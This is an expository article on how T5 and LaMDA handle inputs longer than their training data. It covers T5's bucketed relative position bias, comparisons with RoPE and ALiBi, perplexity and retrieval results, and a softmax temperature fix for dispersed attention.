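# Length generalization of pretrained language models: T5, LaMDA and inputs longer than their training data

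## What counts as an input longer than the training data?

Length generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep its performance on inputs longer than those in its training data. Some papers call it extrapolation. It matters for language models because long training examples take a lot of compute and are often scarce. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, in which the compute needed for the central operation grows with the square of the input length. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave this as its reason for leaving long sequences to the final stages of pretraining. Anil, Wu and colleagues point out in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) that in fields such as theorem proving, the number of available problems drops quickly as the problems get longer.

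Google introduced the language model T5 in 2019. It announced a second model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and described it in a paper in 2022. Both models represent the order of a text by the distance between its tokens, which should let them run on inputs of any length, but how well they perform on longer inputs depends on what "longer" means. A book chapter may be longer than any text in a model's training data, while a string of forty digits may be longer than only the last few thousand training examples.

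### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats tokens as the basic units of text, many of them whole words and others pieces of words or single characters. T5 and LaMDA each have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. How a text is split affects its length in tokens. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Google models to add, and put spaces between the digits so that each digit would become its own token. Without the spaces, two numbers with the same number of digits could have been split into different numbers of tokens.

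The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token draw on the others. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, describe it as replacing each element of a sequence by a weighted average of the rest. To get the weights, the layer computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. In the standard form, which Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Length Extrapolation of Transformers*, set out in their survey, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is the product of one token's query and the other's key, scaled by the vector size *d*:

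score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

A function called the softmax then turns the scores of token *i* into positive weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, n))]

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token *i* is the average of all the values under these weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned parameters. The two formulas don't fix *n*, the number of tokens, so the same parameters can be applied to ten tokens or ten thousand. Because the weights always sum to one, the average weight per token is smaller when there are more tokens.

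The original Transformer had two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output one token at a time. In the encoder, every token can attend to every other. In the decoder, a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones by setting the scores of those later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. An encoder-decoder model therefore has separate input and output lengths. Many later models keep only the decoder, so the question, any intermediate steps and the answer form one sequence and count toward one length.

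### Why attention needs positions

Attention without position information treats its input as a set, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog." Decoder-only models are a partial exception, as research mentioned by Zhao and colleagues suggests that they can learn positions without any explicit signal. Designers have supplied information about word order in two main ways.

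An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector, which the model adds to the token's vector before the first layer. In the learned version, the vectors are stored in a table with one row per position, and the model learns their values during training. A model with 512 rows has no position vectors for the last 88 tokens of a 600-token input, and any rows a developer adds would be untrained. The original Transformer could also compute its position vectors from sines and cosines, which gives a vector for positions past 512, but according to Zhao and colleagues, researchers later found that this version extrapolates poorly too.

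A relative encoding leaves the token vectors alone and changes the attention score, using only the distance between the two tokens:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) + p(j − i)

In the simplest form, which T5 uses, the position term *p* is a number added to the score. Each attention head learns its own set of these numbers, known together as the T5 bias, and uses the same number for all distances beyond 128 tokens. The model can therefore compute a score for two tokens 10,000 apart, even if no training example was that long.

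But a model that can compute a score for an input can still get that input wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe the advantage of relative encodings carefully, saying they are "theoretically capable of running on unseen lengths".

### Which training?

"Longer than the training data" is ambiguous unless the stage of training is specified. In pretraining, a model learns from abundant unlabeled text through a task such as predicting words or filling in missing ones (Roberts and Raffel, 2020, *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*). Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of labeled examples, often for a single task.

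Few-shot prompting involves no further training, so it is natural to compare the length of a new problem with that of the longest worked example in the prompt. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, for example, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) joined several solved programming problems into one text, added an unsolved one and gave the result to a pretrained model to continue.

Researchers usually measure success in pretraining by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. For tasks with a definite answer, researchers often use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token in it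 is right. At the same per-token accuracy, exact match falls as answers get longer. If a model gets 99% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it will get a 40-token answer entirely right about 67% of the time.

Pretraining normally uses a fixed window of *L* tokens. *SkyLadder* (2025) describes how developers commonly pack documents of varying lengths into sequences of length *L* and mark the boundaries with an end-of-sequence token. Because of this packing, *L* is only an upper limit on the context length the model has learned to use. For example, a 512-token sequence may hold four short web pages, so none of its tokens has a relevant neighbor 500 tokens away.

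The window can also change during pretraining. Meta increased the window of its largest Llama 3 model from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six steps, using roughly 800 billion training tokens. An input of 50,000 tokens was far longer than the window at the start of this process but fit within it by the end.

### T5 and LaMDA

T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", is an encoder-decoder model that comes in sizes from about 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It treats every task as turning one text into another. For example, given the input "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut." Raffel and colleagues used it for translation, summarization, question answering and text classification, and released the pretrained models for others to fine-tune.

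T5's pretraining removed 15% of the tokens from passages of English web text and trained the model to restore them. Sequences had a maximum length of 512 tokens, roughly a page of English, in both pretraining and the standard fine-tuning runs.

LaMDA is a family of decoder-only dialogue models with 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) pretrained them on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, using T5's relative attention to represent position. They then fine-tuned the models on crowdworkers' ratings, to make the replies more sensible and less harmful, and on examples of how to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. Google researchers also used the pretrained models without the dialogue fine-tuning as a general testbed, including for the experiments on length.

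Google seems never to have published a pretraining sequence length for LaMDA under that name. The description of pretraining and the table of hyperparameters in *LaMDA* both give the batch size as 256,000 tokens but omit the sequence length. A batch of that size could be 256 sequences of 1,000 tokens or 128 sequences of 2,000.

There is indirect evidence that LaMDA had a context window of 1,024 tokens. Austin and colleagues used unnamed models with up to 137 billion parameters, trained on 2.97 billion documents and 2.81 trillion tokens, which match LaMDA's figures. Nye and colleagues write that their own models correspond to these, and they report a context window of 1,024 tokens for the largest. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) name LaMDA as their pretrained model and use inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 256, but these lengths are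 for fine-tuning. They also give 2.49 trillion pretraining tokens instead of 2.81 trillion, so they may have had a different version of the model.

The evidence is scattered because Google did not let its researchers name LaMDA in the early papers, according to *Google LaMDA LLM*, an index of those papers on the essayist Gwern's website. So 1,024 is only a good guess, but the exact number hardly matters for tests on strings of a few dozen bits.

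### Three senses of "too long"

An input can be **longer than the pretraining length**. A 15,000-token document, for example, is about 29 times T5's pretraining length of 512 tokens. About 93% of the token pairs in the document are farther apart than any pair in a pretraining sequence, and the weights in each softmax, which sum to one, are spread over 15,000 tokens. Attention is therefore operating outside the range in which it was trained. Fine-tuning on long documents can help, and it gives the model a second, larger training length. To interpret a report that T5 "handles" 15,000 tokens, a reader therefore needs to know the length of the fine-tuning examples.

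An input can be longer than a model's fine-tuning examples but still much shorter than its pretraining window. In the parity task, a model must decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. If each bit is one token, a 40-bit string with its answer takes up fewer than fifty tokens, a small fraction of any plausible pretraining window for LaMDA.

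Such a test may be hard even though pretraining has already covered the distances. Fine-tuning changes the parameters using examples in which the answer never comes more than twenty-odd tokens after the first bit, and a rule that works only within that range fits those examples as well as a general rule does. Nye and colleagues ran the same type of test with addition, fine-tuning on numbers of one to eight digits and testing on numbers of nine and ten digits.

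**More reasoning steps at the same token count.** Longer random strings usually contain more ones, so the ordinary parity test changes both the length and the number of ones. Anil and colleagues separated the two by fixing every string at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones, from 10 to 20 in fine-tuning and from 1 to 30 in the test. A test string with 25 ones has as many tokens as the fine-tuning strings, at the same positions and distances, so unfamiliar distances cannot explain a model's failure on it.

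This test follows from their definition of length as the number of times a starting state changes. Someone who solves parity from left to right keeps a running note, "even so far" or "odd so far", and changes it only at a one. They read thirty bits whether the input has 15 ones or 25, and only the number of changes grows. A model that had learned this procedure should therefore find 25 ones no harder than 15.

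Their second task uses short Python programs that assign true or false to variables. The length of these programs can also be measured in two ways: by the number of lines, or by the number of assignments in the longest chain on which the final answer depends. Two sixteen-line programs can differ greatly in the second measure.

These kinds of length are less separate when a model writes out its work. A scratchpad is a series of intermediate steps that the model produces before its answer. To add 29 and 57, Nye and colleagues' models first wrote the sum of the last digits with its carry, then the sum of the first digits, and then 86. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. With a scratchpad, it can produce more tokens for a harder problem and refer back to its earlier results.

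These written workspaces grow with the computation, so a short problem with many steps can turn into a long sequence. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists this growth as a weakness, along with the difficulty of using the workspaces reliably over long sequences. Nye and colleagues ran into the length problem when they had a model trace Python programs line by line. The model could generate at most 512 tokens, and the correct traces fit within that limit for only 212 of their 500 test problems.

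## How does T5's relative position bias handle distances it has not seen?

T5 treats distances longer than any in its training data like the long distances it was trained on. Its position encoding, the T5 bias, sorts distances into buckets and learns one number for each bucket. The last bucket has no upper limit, so two tokens 5,000 apart get the number that T5 learned from tokens roughly 100 to 500 apart.

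Google's developers expected this to help with long inputs, and wrote in a code comment that the grouping "should allow for more graceful generalization to longer sequences" than those in training. Some users came to treat this as an established fact. The software library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used to print a warning that T5 inputs longer than 512 tokens would cause indexing errors. When a user called marksverhdei reported the warning as a bug, one reply agreed that T5 has no fixed maximum and added that it "has shown to generalize well to longer sequences". Another participant insisted that 512 was the limit and could not be changed. T5 does run on longer inputs, but the design of the bias only partly determines how well it handles them.

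### From distance to bucket

In T5, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) + b[bucket(j − i)]

where *b* is the attention head's table of 32 learned numbers. The first term measures how well the contents of the two tokens match, and the second is a preference for certain distances. T5 leaves out the usual division by √d, as Xiao and Zhu note, and compensates through the starting values of its parameters.

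The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding *b* to a score multiplies the token's weight by exp(*b*) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A bias of 2 makes this weight about 7.4 times as large, and a bias of −2 cuts it to about 14% of its original value. A strong match in content can still outweigh an unfavorable bias.

All the layers in a stack share one set of these tables. T5-Base has 12 heads, so its encoder's position encoding consists of 384 of the model's roughly 220 million parameters.

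The rule for choosing a bucket appears in Hugging Face's *modeling t5*, the file that defines the model in the company's library. In the encoder, a token can attend in both directions, so 16 buckets serve tokens at or before the current position and 16 serve later ones. For a distance of *d* tokens, the rule is:

- If d is less than 8, bucket = d.
- If d is 8 or more, bucket = 8 + ⌊8 · log(d/8) / log(128/8)⌋, up to a maximum of 15.
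- If the other token comes later in the text, add 16.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Since 128/8 is 16, the second line simplifies to 8 + ⌊2 · log₂(d/8)⌋, so the bucket number rises by two each time the distance doubles. For a distance of 20, d/8 is 2.5 and its base-2 logarithm is about 1.32. Twice that is 2.64, which rounds down to 2, so the bucket is 10. A distance of 60 gives 8 + 5 = 13, and a distance of 100 gives 8 + 7 = 15. A distance of 5,000 would give 8 + 18 = 26, but the highest bucket is 15, so it goes there.

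The decoder needs a different version because its causal mask hides later tokens. It uses all 32 buckets for earlier tokens, which allows finer distinctions. Distances from 0 to 15 each have their own bucket, and for larger ones the rule is

bucket = 16 + ⌊16 · log(d/16) / log(128/16)⌋, up to a maximum of 31.

| Distance to an earlier token | Encoder bucket | Distances that share it | Decoder bucket | Distances that share it |
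|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 only | 5 | 5 only |
| 20 | 10 | 16–22 | 17 | 19–20 |
| 60 | 13 | 46–63 | 26 | 59–66 |
| 100 | 15 | 91 and up | 30 | 99–112 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 91 and up | 31 | 113 and up |

The last bucket in T5's relative position bias starts at a distance of 91 tokens in the encoder and 113 in the decoder, because it covers the final logarithmic step below 128 as well as everything above. Descriptions of the bias usually give the limit as 128 tokens, which is the value in the formula and the default setting listed in Hugging Face's *T5* documentation. The encoder never uses bucket 16, because it would be for a later token at distance zero, which cannot exist.

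Not all published versions of the formula match the code. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) gives a general version that matches the decoder's rule. *KERPLE* (Chi, Ramadge and colleagues, 2022) omits the initial "16 +", evidently by mistake, since distance 16 would then share a bucket number with distance 0.

The formula fixes which distances share a bias value, but training determines the values. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) plots them for the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a T5 model with extra training in following instructions. One attention head strongly favored nearby tokens, while another suppressed them and left distant tokens accessible. The T5 bias therefore has no built-in preference for recent text.

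T5's decoder also uses cross-attention to read the encoder's output, and T5 adds no position bias there. *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (2024) attributes this to the lack of a natural distance between an output step and an input token. For instance, no set number of tokens separates the third word of a summary from the 3,000th word of the document. The decoder has to find that word by its content and any position information in the encoder's vectors. Unfamiliar distances therefore never arise in cross-attention, but a longer document does give the decoder more tokens to choose from.

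The design is still in use. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes a new encoder with the same 32 buckets and the same limit of 128.

### What changes beyond 512 tokens

T5 was pretrained on 512-token sequences, which contain distances of up to 511. These distances cover every bucket in use, including the last, so T5 never has to use an untrained position bias on a longer input.

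A longer input does put more tokens in the last bucket for each direction. For a token in the middle of a 512-token encoder input, 181 tokens are at distances of 90 or less, counting the token itself and the 90 on either side. The other 331 tokens, or 65% of the input, are in the two last buckets. In the middle of a 15,000-token input, there are still 181 nearby tokens, but the last buckets now hold 14,819, or 99% of the input.

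This can upset a balance that a head learned in training. Suppose all tokens match equally well in content, and a head has learned to split its attention evenly between the 181 nearby tokens and the 331 far ones in a 512-token input. Each nearby token then has about 1.8 times the weight of a far one. With the same learned biases, the nearby tokens get only about 2% of the attention at 15,000 tokens. Real tokens do not match equally well, and a very good match may still stand out, but the bias no longer has the effect it had in pretraining. This is one form of dispersed attention, in which attention weights flatten as more tokens share a total of one.

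The last bucket also covers a much wider range of distances on long inputs than it did in training. During pretraining, a token in that bucket was at most 511 tokens away, perhaps in the previous paragraph. In a 15,000-token document, it could be in another chapter. Both tokens get the same bias, so a head cannot use the bias to favor the nearer one.

Raffel and colleagues noted that a single layer cannot distinguish such distances, but that later layers can become sensitive to longer distances by combining local information. For example, one layer could record in a token's vector that a heading lies 80 tokens back. In the next layer, a token 80 positions further on could use that record to locate the heading 160 tokens back. With a dozen layers, this could in principle reach well beyond 512 tokens, but pretraining does not train the model on chains that long.

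Grouping also makes the bias imprecise at short range. An encoder layer cannot distinguish a distance of 20 from one of 21 by the bias alone. This probably matters little in ordinary prose, but to add two long numbers, a model has to pair each digit with the digit of the same place value in the other number, and being one position off gives a wrong answer.

### How RoPE and ALiBi treat the same distances

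Two other relative encodings became common after T5. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed rate θ. Each pair contributes the following to the score, before scaling:

|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

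Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows and φ is the angle between them before rotation. The score depends on the positions *i* and *j* only through the distance between them. Each pair has its own θ, so the pairs respond differently to distance, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token covers about half a radian in a 512-token sequence. At a distance of 5,000 tokens it reaches 5 radians, which is most of the way around the circle and far outside the range in training. RoPE thus computes a new value for an unseen distance, whereas the T5 bias reuses a learned one.

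Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed ALiBi, short for "Attention with Linear Biases". It subtracts a penalty in proportion to distance:

score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) − m · (i − j)

ALiBi gives each head a different slope *m*, fixed in advance. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Learned slopes were also tried but did not extrapolate well. At a distance of 20, the steepest head subtracts 10 from the score, which makes the token's weight negligible, while the shallowest subtracts only 0.08. At 5,000, even the shallowest head subtracts almost 20. If all tokens match equally well in content, this head gives at least 86% of its attention to the nearest 512 tokens, however long the input is. ALiBi therefore avoids the crowding that affects T5's last bucket, but only by giving distant text little weight.

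### The first test

Raffel and colleagues published no experiment on whether the T5 bias extrapolates. Press and colleagues say their comparison was the first to show that it extrapolates better than sinusoidal encoding or RoPE.

"Train Short, Test Long" trained versions of an existing decoder-only language model, with 247 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from English Wikipedia. The versions differed only in position encoding and training length. All had 16 layers and eight heads, made 205 passes through the data and started from the same random seed. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the encodings. It is only indirect evidence about Google's pretrained T5, which it did not test and which has an encoder, a different pretraining task and far more varied training data.

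These are the perplexities (lower is better) of the models with a training length of 512 tokens:

| Tokens in test input | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 712 | 24.86 | 19.79 | 19.10 | 19.14 |
| 1,112 | 50.36 | 22.01 | 18.77 | 18.68 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
| 5,512 | 240.44 | 43.14 | 29.54 | 18.36 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

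Small differences in this table mean little, because Press and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.24 for one sinusoidal model, which is three times the difference between the T5 bias and ALiBi at 512 tokens.

The original Transformer's sinusoidal encoding, which its designers had thought might extrapolate, stops improving about 20 tokens past the training length and begins to fail after 50. RoPE improves slightly for about 200 tokens past that length, then gets steadily worse.

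The T5 bias does much better, improving until the input is about twice the training length. At 1,512 tokens, its perplexity is 18.91, still below its starting value, but by 2,512 tokens it has risen above that value. At 12,512 tokens, perplexity is more than three times its starting value, and the model has lost most of its advantage over RoPE. Perplexity rises gradually on these longer inputs, with no sudden break at 513 tokens, which fits a design in which every position number has been trained.

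Longer training sequences postponed the decline. Press and colleagues also trained models with the T5 bias on 1,024 and 3,072 tokens:

| Training length | Perplexity at that length | Best perplexity | Perplexity at 12,000–12,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.65 | 18.77, at 1,112 tokens | 64.94 |
| 1,024 | 18.80 | 18.30, at 1,824 tokens | 33.35 |
| 3,072 | 18.01 | 17.68, at 6,072 tokens | 18.93 |

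In each case the best result came at roughly twice the training length. Press and colleagues based their version on Hugging Face's and presumably kept its default settings, in which case the last bucket started at 113 tokens in all three models. The models differed in how many tokens fell into that bucket during training. For the final token of a 512-token sequence, it holds 399 tokens. At 12,512 tokens it holds 12,399, about 31 times as many. For the model with a training length of 3,072, the number rises only from 2,959 to 11,959 in the longest test in the table, a factor of four. This is what one would expect if crowding in the last bucket were the problem, although it doesn't rule out other effects of longer training sequences.

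The improvement up to twice the training length disappeared when Press and colleagues changed how they divided the test text. They had first cut it into separate windows. Tokens near the start of a window have little context to help with prediction, and longer windows leave fewer such tokens. They then repeated the test with a window that moved forward one token at a time, so that every prediction had as much context as possible. In this second test, the perplexity of the 512-token model with the T5 bias rose from 17.92 at 512 tokens to 18.51 at 1,024, 22.62 at 2,048 and 30.77 at 3,072. They describe the T5 bias as staying "relatively flat" in this test, which is fair for the 1,024-token model up to 2,048 tokens, where perplexity rose from 17.65 to 18.51, but not for the 512-token model.

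ALiBi's perplexity stayed nearly flat, at 17.98 for 512 tokens and 18.30 for 3,072, but it did not improve. Press and colleagues concluded that ALiBi might not be using any context beyond its training length. The T5 bias also tolerated a moderate amount of extra text, but neither method showed that a model could benefit from reading further back than it had in training.

*KERPLE* tested a compromise between the two. Its main method subtracts a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the distance:

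penalty = r₁ · log(1 + r₂ · distance)

Each head learns its own r₁ and r₂. The curve resembles the logarithmic spacing of T5's buckets, but it keeps changing past 128 tokens, so a token 5,000 away gets a larger penalty than one 500 away. This method needs only 24 learned numbers for 12 heads, compared with 384 for the T5 bias. But the penalty can only grow with distance, so a head cannot learn a bias toward distant tokens, as some of T5's heads do.

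Chi, Ramadge and colleagues trained 162-million-parameter models on 512-token sequences of web text, computer code and scientific papers, and tested them on up to 16,384 tokens. The logarithmic penalty generally extrapolated better than the T5 bias, though it was sometimes slightly worse at the shorter lengths. This suggests the flat last bucket is a weakness, at least in next-token prediction, where recent text usually matters most.

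### The cost in speed

Training on short sequences is meant to save compute, but the T5 bias did not save any in Press and colleagues' experiments. With a training length of 512 tokens, the model with the T5 bias processed 14,400 words per second in training, compared with 28,500 for the sinusoidal model, 28,300 for ALiBi and 20,000 for RoPE. At 3,072 tokens, it processed 4,300, compared with 15,300 for the sinusoidal model. It also used somewhat more memory in training, and in the tests it ran out of memory on inputs longer than about 13,000 tokens, while the models with the other three encodings did not.

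A developer who wanted good predictions on long inputs could have trained the sinusoidal model on 3,072 tokens from the start. This was slightly faster than training with the T5 bias on 512 tokens, and the perplexity at 3,072 tokens was 18.67, slightly better than the 18.77 that the T5 bias reached at its best length.

Much of this slowdown seems to come from the software and hardware. Press and colleagues mention that when Google researchers ran an earlier benchmark on Google's own chips and T5 code, the T5 bias was only 8.7% slower than the sinusoidal encoding. In the *KERPLE* experiments, which used a newer graphics processor, the logarithmic penalty was only 9.7% faster than the T5 bias. The implementation also slowed RoPE. After finishing their experiments, Press and colleagues learned that a better one would have made RoPE only 2% slower than the sinusoidal encoding, with no effect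 on its perplexity.

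## What happens when a pretrained T5 reads text far beyond its training length?

Some versions of T5 can find a number hidden in 15,000 tokens of filler text every time, although T5's pretraining sequences had at most 512 tokens. Other versions cannot predict ordinary text of 2,048 tokens. Chi and colleagues obtained both results in 2023 by running released T5 models on long inputs without further training. They attributed the failures to dispersed attention, and found that changing one number, the softmax temperature, prevented most of them.

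### Results with the models as released

The versions that failed at prediction are known as "LM-adapted" (language-model-adapted) T5. T5's pretraining task is to fill gaps marked by special tokens, so the model never practices reading or writing text without such marks. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) therefore trained T5 to continue a passage from its opening, as described in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. This extra training lasted up to 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the original pretraining. They started from a revised T5 pretrained only on web text, according to Hugging Face's *Google's T5 Version 1.1*, the description published with one of these models.

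Chi and colleagues measured the perplexity of the adapted models on 500 sequences at each length:

| Tokens | T5-Large (0.8 billion parameters) | T5-XL (3 billion) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 35.9 | 28.3 | 109 |
| 2,048 | 40.1 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 4,096 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 8,192 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 15,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

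The larger models broke down at shorter input lengths, and XXL was already degrading at 1,024 tokens. The breakdown was far more abrupt than in the small decoder-only models that Press and colleagues trained with the T5 bias, whose perplexity only tripled at 24 times their training length.

For tasks with a definite answer, Chi and colleagues used Flan-T5, which can follow instructions. They chose three retrieval tasks in which most of the input is irrelevant:

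- In topic retrieval, the model has to name the first topic of a long conversation that covers several.
- In line retrieval, it gets hundreds of lines, each pairing a key with a value, and has to return the value for one key.
- In passkey retrieval, it has to return a passkey hidden in junk text.

The longest inputs had about 15,000 tokens in all three tasks. Accuracy changed as follows between the shortest and longest inputs:

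| Task | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (5 to 25 topics) | 99% → 83% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% |
| Line (200 to 680 lines) | 97% → 92% | 96% → 26% | 100% → 82% |
| Passkey | 62% → 9% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Neither model size nor task alone predicts these scores. Flan-T5-Large was the worst at finding the passkey but the best at retrieving a line from the longest inputs, where XL failed three times out of four. Even the "short" inputs were well beyond 512 tokens. The temperatures Chi and colleagues list for each setting imply roughly 2,700 tokens for five topics, 4,600 for 200 lines and 5,100 for the shortest passkey test. Flan-T5-Large's 62% score could therefore already include some loss from length, or the model may just be bad at this task.

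The unmodified Flan-T5-XXL averaged 97% over all the retrieval settings. LongChat-13B-16K, which has a different architecture and slightly more parameters and was fine-tuned on sequences of 16,000 tokens, averaged 93%. On 680 lines, Flan-T5-XXL scored 82% and LongChat 59%. So T5's position encoding does not prevent a model from using information thousands of tokens away.

It is unclear why Flan-T5 did so well when the adapted T5 did so badly. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes Flan-T5 as the adapted T5 with further training on 1,836 tasks phrased as instructions. That training may have made the model more robust. But Chi and colleagues also tested the two models on different tasks, the adapted T5 only on prediction and Flan-T5 only on tasks with answers. A model that handles long inputs poorly may still manage retrieval, which needs only a short answer from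 one place, whereas perplexity counts errors on every token. Testing both models on both kinds of task would separate these explanations.

The models' training lengths could also differ. Chi and colleagues use 512 tokens, T5's pretraining length, as the reference for both models. Lester and colleagues mention T5's "shorter sequence length" as one possible reason their adapted models did poorly with prompts written for GPT-3, which suggests that the extra training stage did not lengthen the inputs much. Flan-T5's instruction training included prompts with two, three or five worked examples. If some of these were longer than 512 tokens, Flan-T5 had an advantage that the shared reference length does not account for.

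A third model, CodeT5+, failed at a practical task, writing the next line of a long program. It has 770 million parameters and was pretrained on computer code, with a training length that Chi and colleagues put at 768 tokens. They counted only exact matches as correct. The model got 19.6% of lines right with 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of preceding code, 2.6% with 4,000 to 5,000, and none with more than 6,000. In a simpler test, it had to give the number returned by one function in about 16,000 tokens of code, and it failed in all 100 cases.

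### Dispersed attention

Attention weights have to add up to one, so every extra token takes a share from the others. Suppose one token has a score 6 points higher than all the rest, which are tied. With *n* tokens, its weight is

weight = e⁶ / (e⁶ + n − 1)

Since e⁶ is about 403, the leading token's weight is 403/914, or 0.44, among 512 tokens and 403/15,402, or 0.026, among 15,000 tokens. It still has 403 times the weight of any other token, but the others together have 97% of the attention, so the attention head's output is mostly an average of irrelevant values.

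Chi and colleagues measured this effect in the encoder of Flan-T5-XL. For each token in each head, they recorded the largest attention weight and the entropy of all the weights. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H = −[w₁ log w₁ + … + wₙ log wₙ]

It is zero when one token has all the weight, and log *n* when all *n* tokens have equal weights. The averages were:

| Task | Largest weight, 512 tokens | Largest weight, 15,000 tokens | Entropy, 512 tokens | Entropy, 15,000 tokens |
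|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 3.47 | 6.63 |
| Line | 0.27 | 0.11 | 3.47 | 7.04 |
| Passkey | 0.32 | 0.24 | 3.09 | 5.97 |

The exponential of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens that share the attention. In line retrieval, this count rises from about 32 tokens (6% of the input) for the short input to about 1,140 (8%) for the long one, so attention spreads out roughly in proportion to input length.

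Flatter attention doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The weights flattened about as much in topic retrieval as in line retrieval, yet Flan-T5-XL scored 100% on topic retrieval and 26% on line retrieval. Chi and colleagues note that the right token can still stand out if its weight stays above the rest. Flattening reduces the margin for error, but some tasks start with a larger margin. The first topic of a conversation, for example, may be easier to distinguish than one line among 680 in the same format.

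### Sharpening attention again

The softmax temperature τ divides every score before the softmax. A temperature below one stretches the differences between scores and so sharpens the attention. In the example, the leading token's weight becomes

weight = exp(6/τ) / [exp(6/τ) + n − 1]

At 15,000 tokens, a temperature of about 0.64 stretches the lead from 6 points to 9.4 and restores the weight of 0.44.

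Chi and colleagues compared three ways to choose the temperature. The simplest, which they took from earlier work, uses only the two lengths:

τ = log(training length) / log(input length)

For 512 and 15,000 tokens, the length-only rule gives 0.65, which is very close to the 0.64 needed in the example because of the lead chosen there. Repeating the example's calculation gives 0.47 for a lead of 3 points and 0.75 for a lead of 10. The length-only rule is right for leads of about 6.2 points, which is log 512, but real attention heads have many different leads.

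Their own two methods measure the model's attention instead. One matches the average largest weight, and the other matches the average entropy. Both follow the same procedure:

1. Run the encoder on text of the training length at the normal temperature of 1, and record the largest weight or the entropy for every token in every head and layer. Take the average.
2. Run it on a few texts of the longer length at temperatures of 1.0, 0.95, 0.9 and so on down to 0.5, and take the same average each time.
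3. Choose the temperature whose average is closest to the one from the short text.
4. Use this temperature throughout the encoder for all inputs of that length.

The procedure needs no correct answers and doesn't change the model's parameters. Inputs within the training length keep a temperature of 1, so performance on them stays the same, whereas fine-tuning a model on long texts can make it worse on short ones.

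For the longest retrieval inputs, matching the largest attention weight gave Flan-T5-XL a temperature between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the task, while matching entropy gave one between 0.5 and 0.6. The search went no lower than 0.5, so fully matching the entropy might have required even sharper attention.

In T5, the position bias is part of the attention score, so the temperature divides it too. At a temperature of 0.65, a bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 22 instead of 7.4. A head that favors nearby tokens therefore favors them more strongly, even if the relevant passage is far away. A lower temperature also can't change which token has the highest score, so if the wrong token has it, that token gets more of the attention.

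### The two formulas

Chi and colleagues also derived approximate formulas for the matched temperatures. They considered only the encoder's first layer. For each token in each head, they sorted the attention scores, and then averaged the sorted lists. The formulas depend on two assumptions about this average list:

- The scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Plots of the measured scores against a normal distribution showed a close fit at both lengths.
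- The highest score is the same for short and long inputs. In Flan-T5-XL, it rose only from 8.71 to 8.97 in line retrieval, and by less in the other two tasks.

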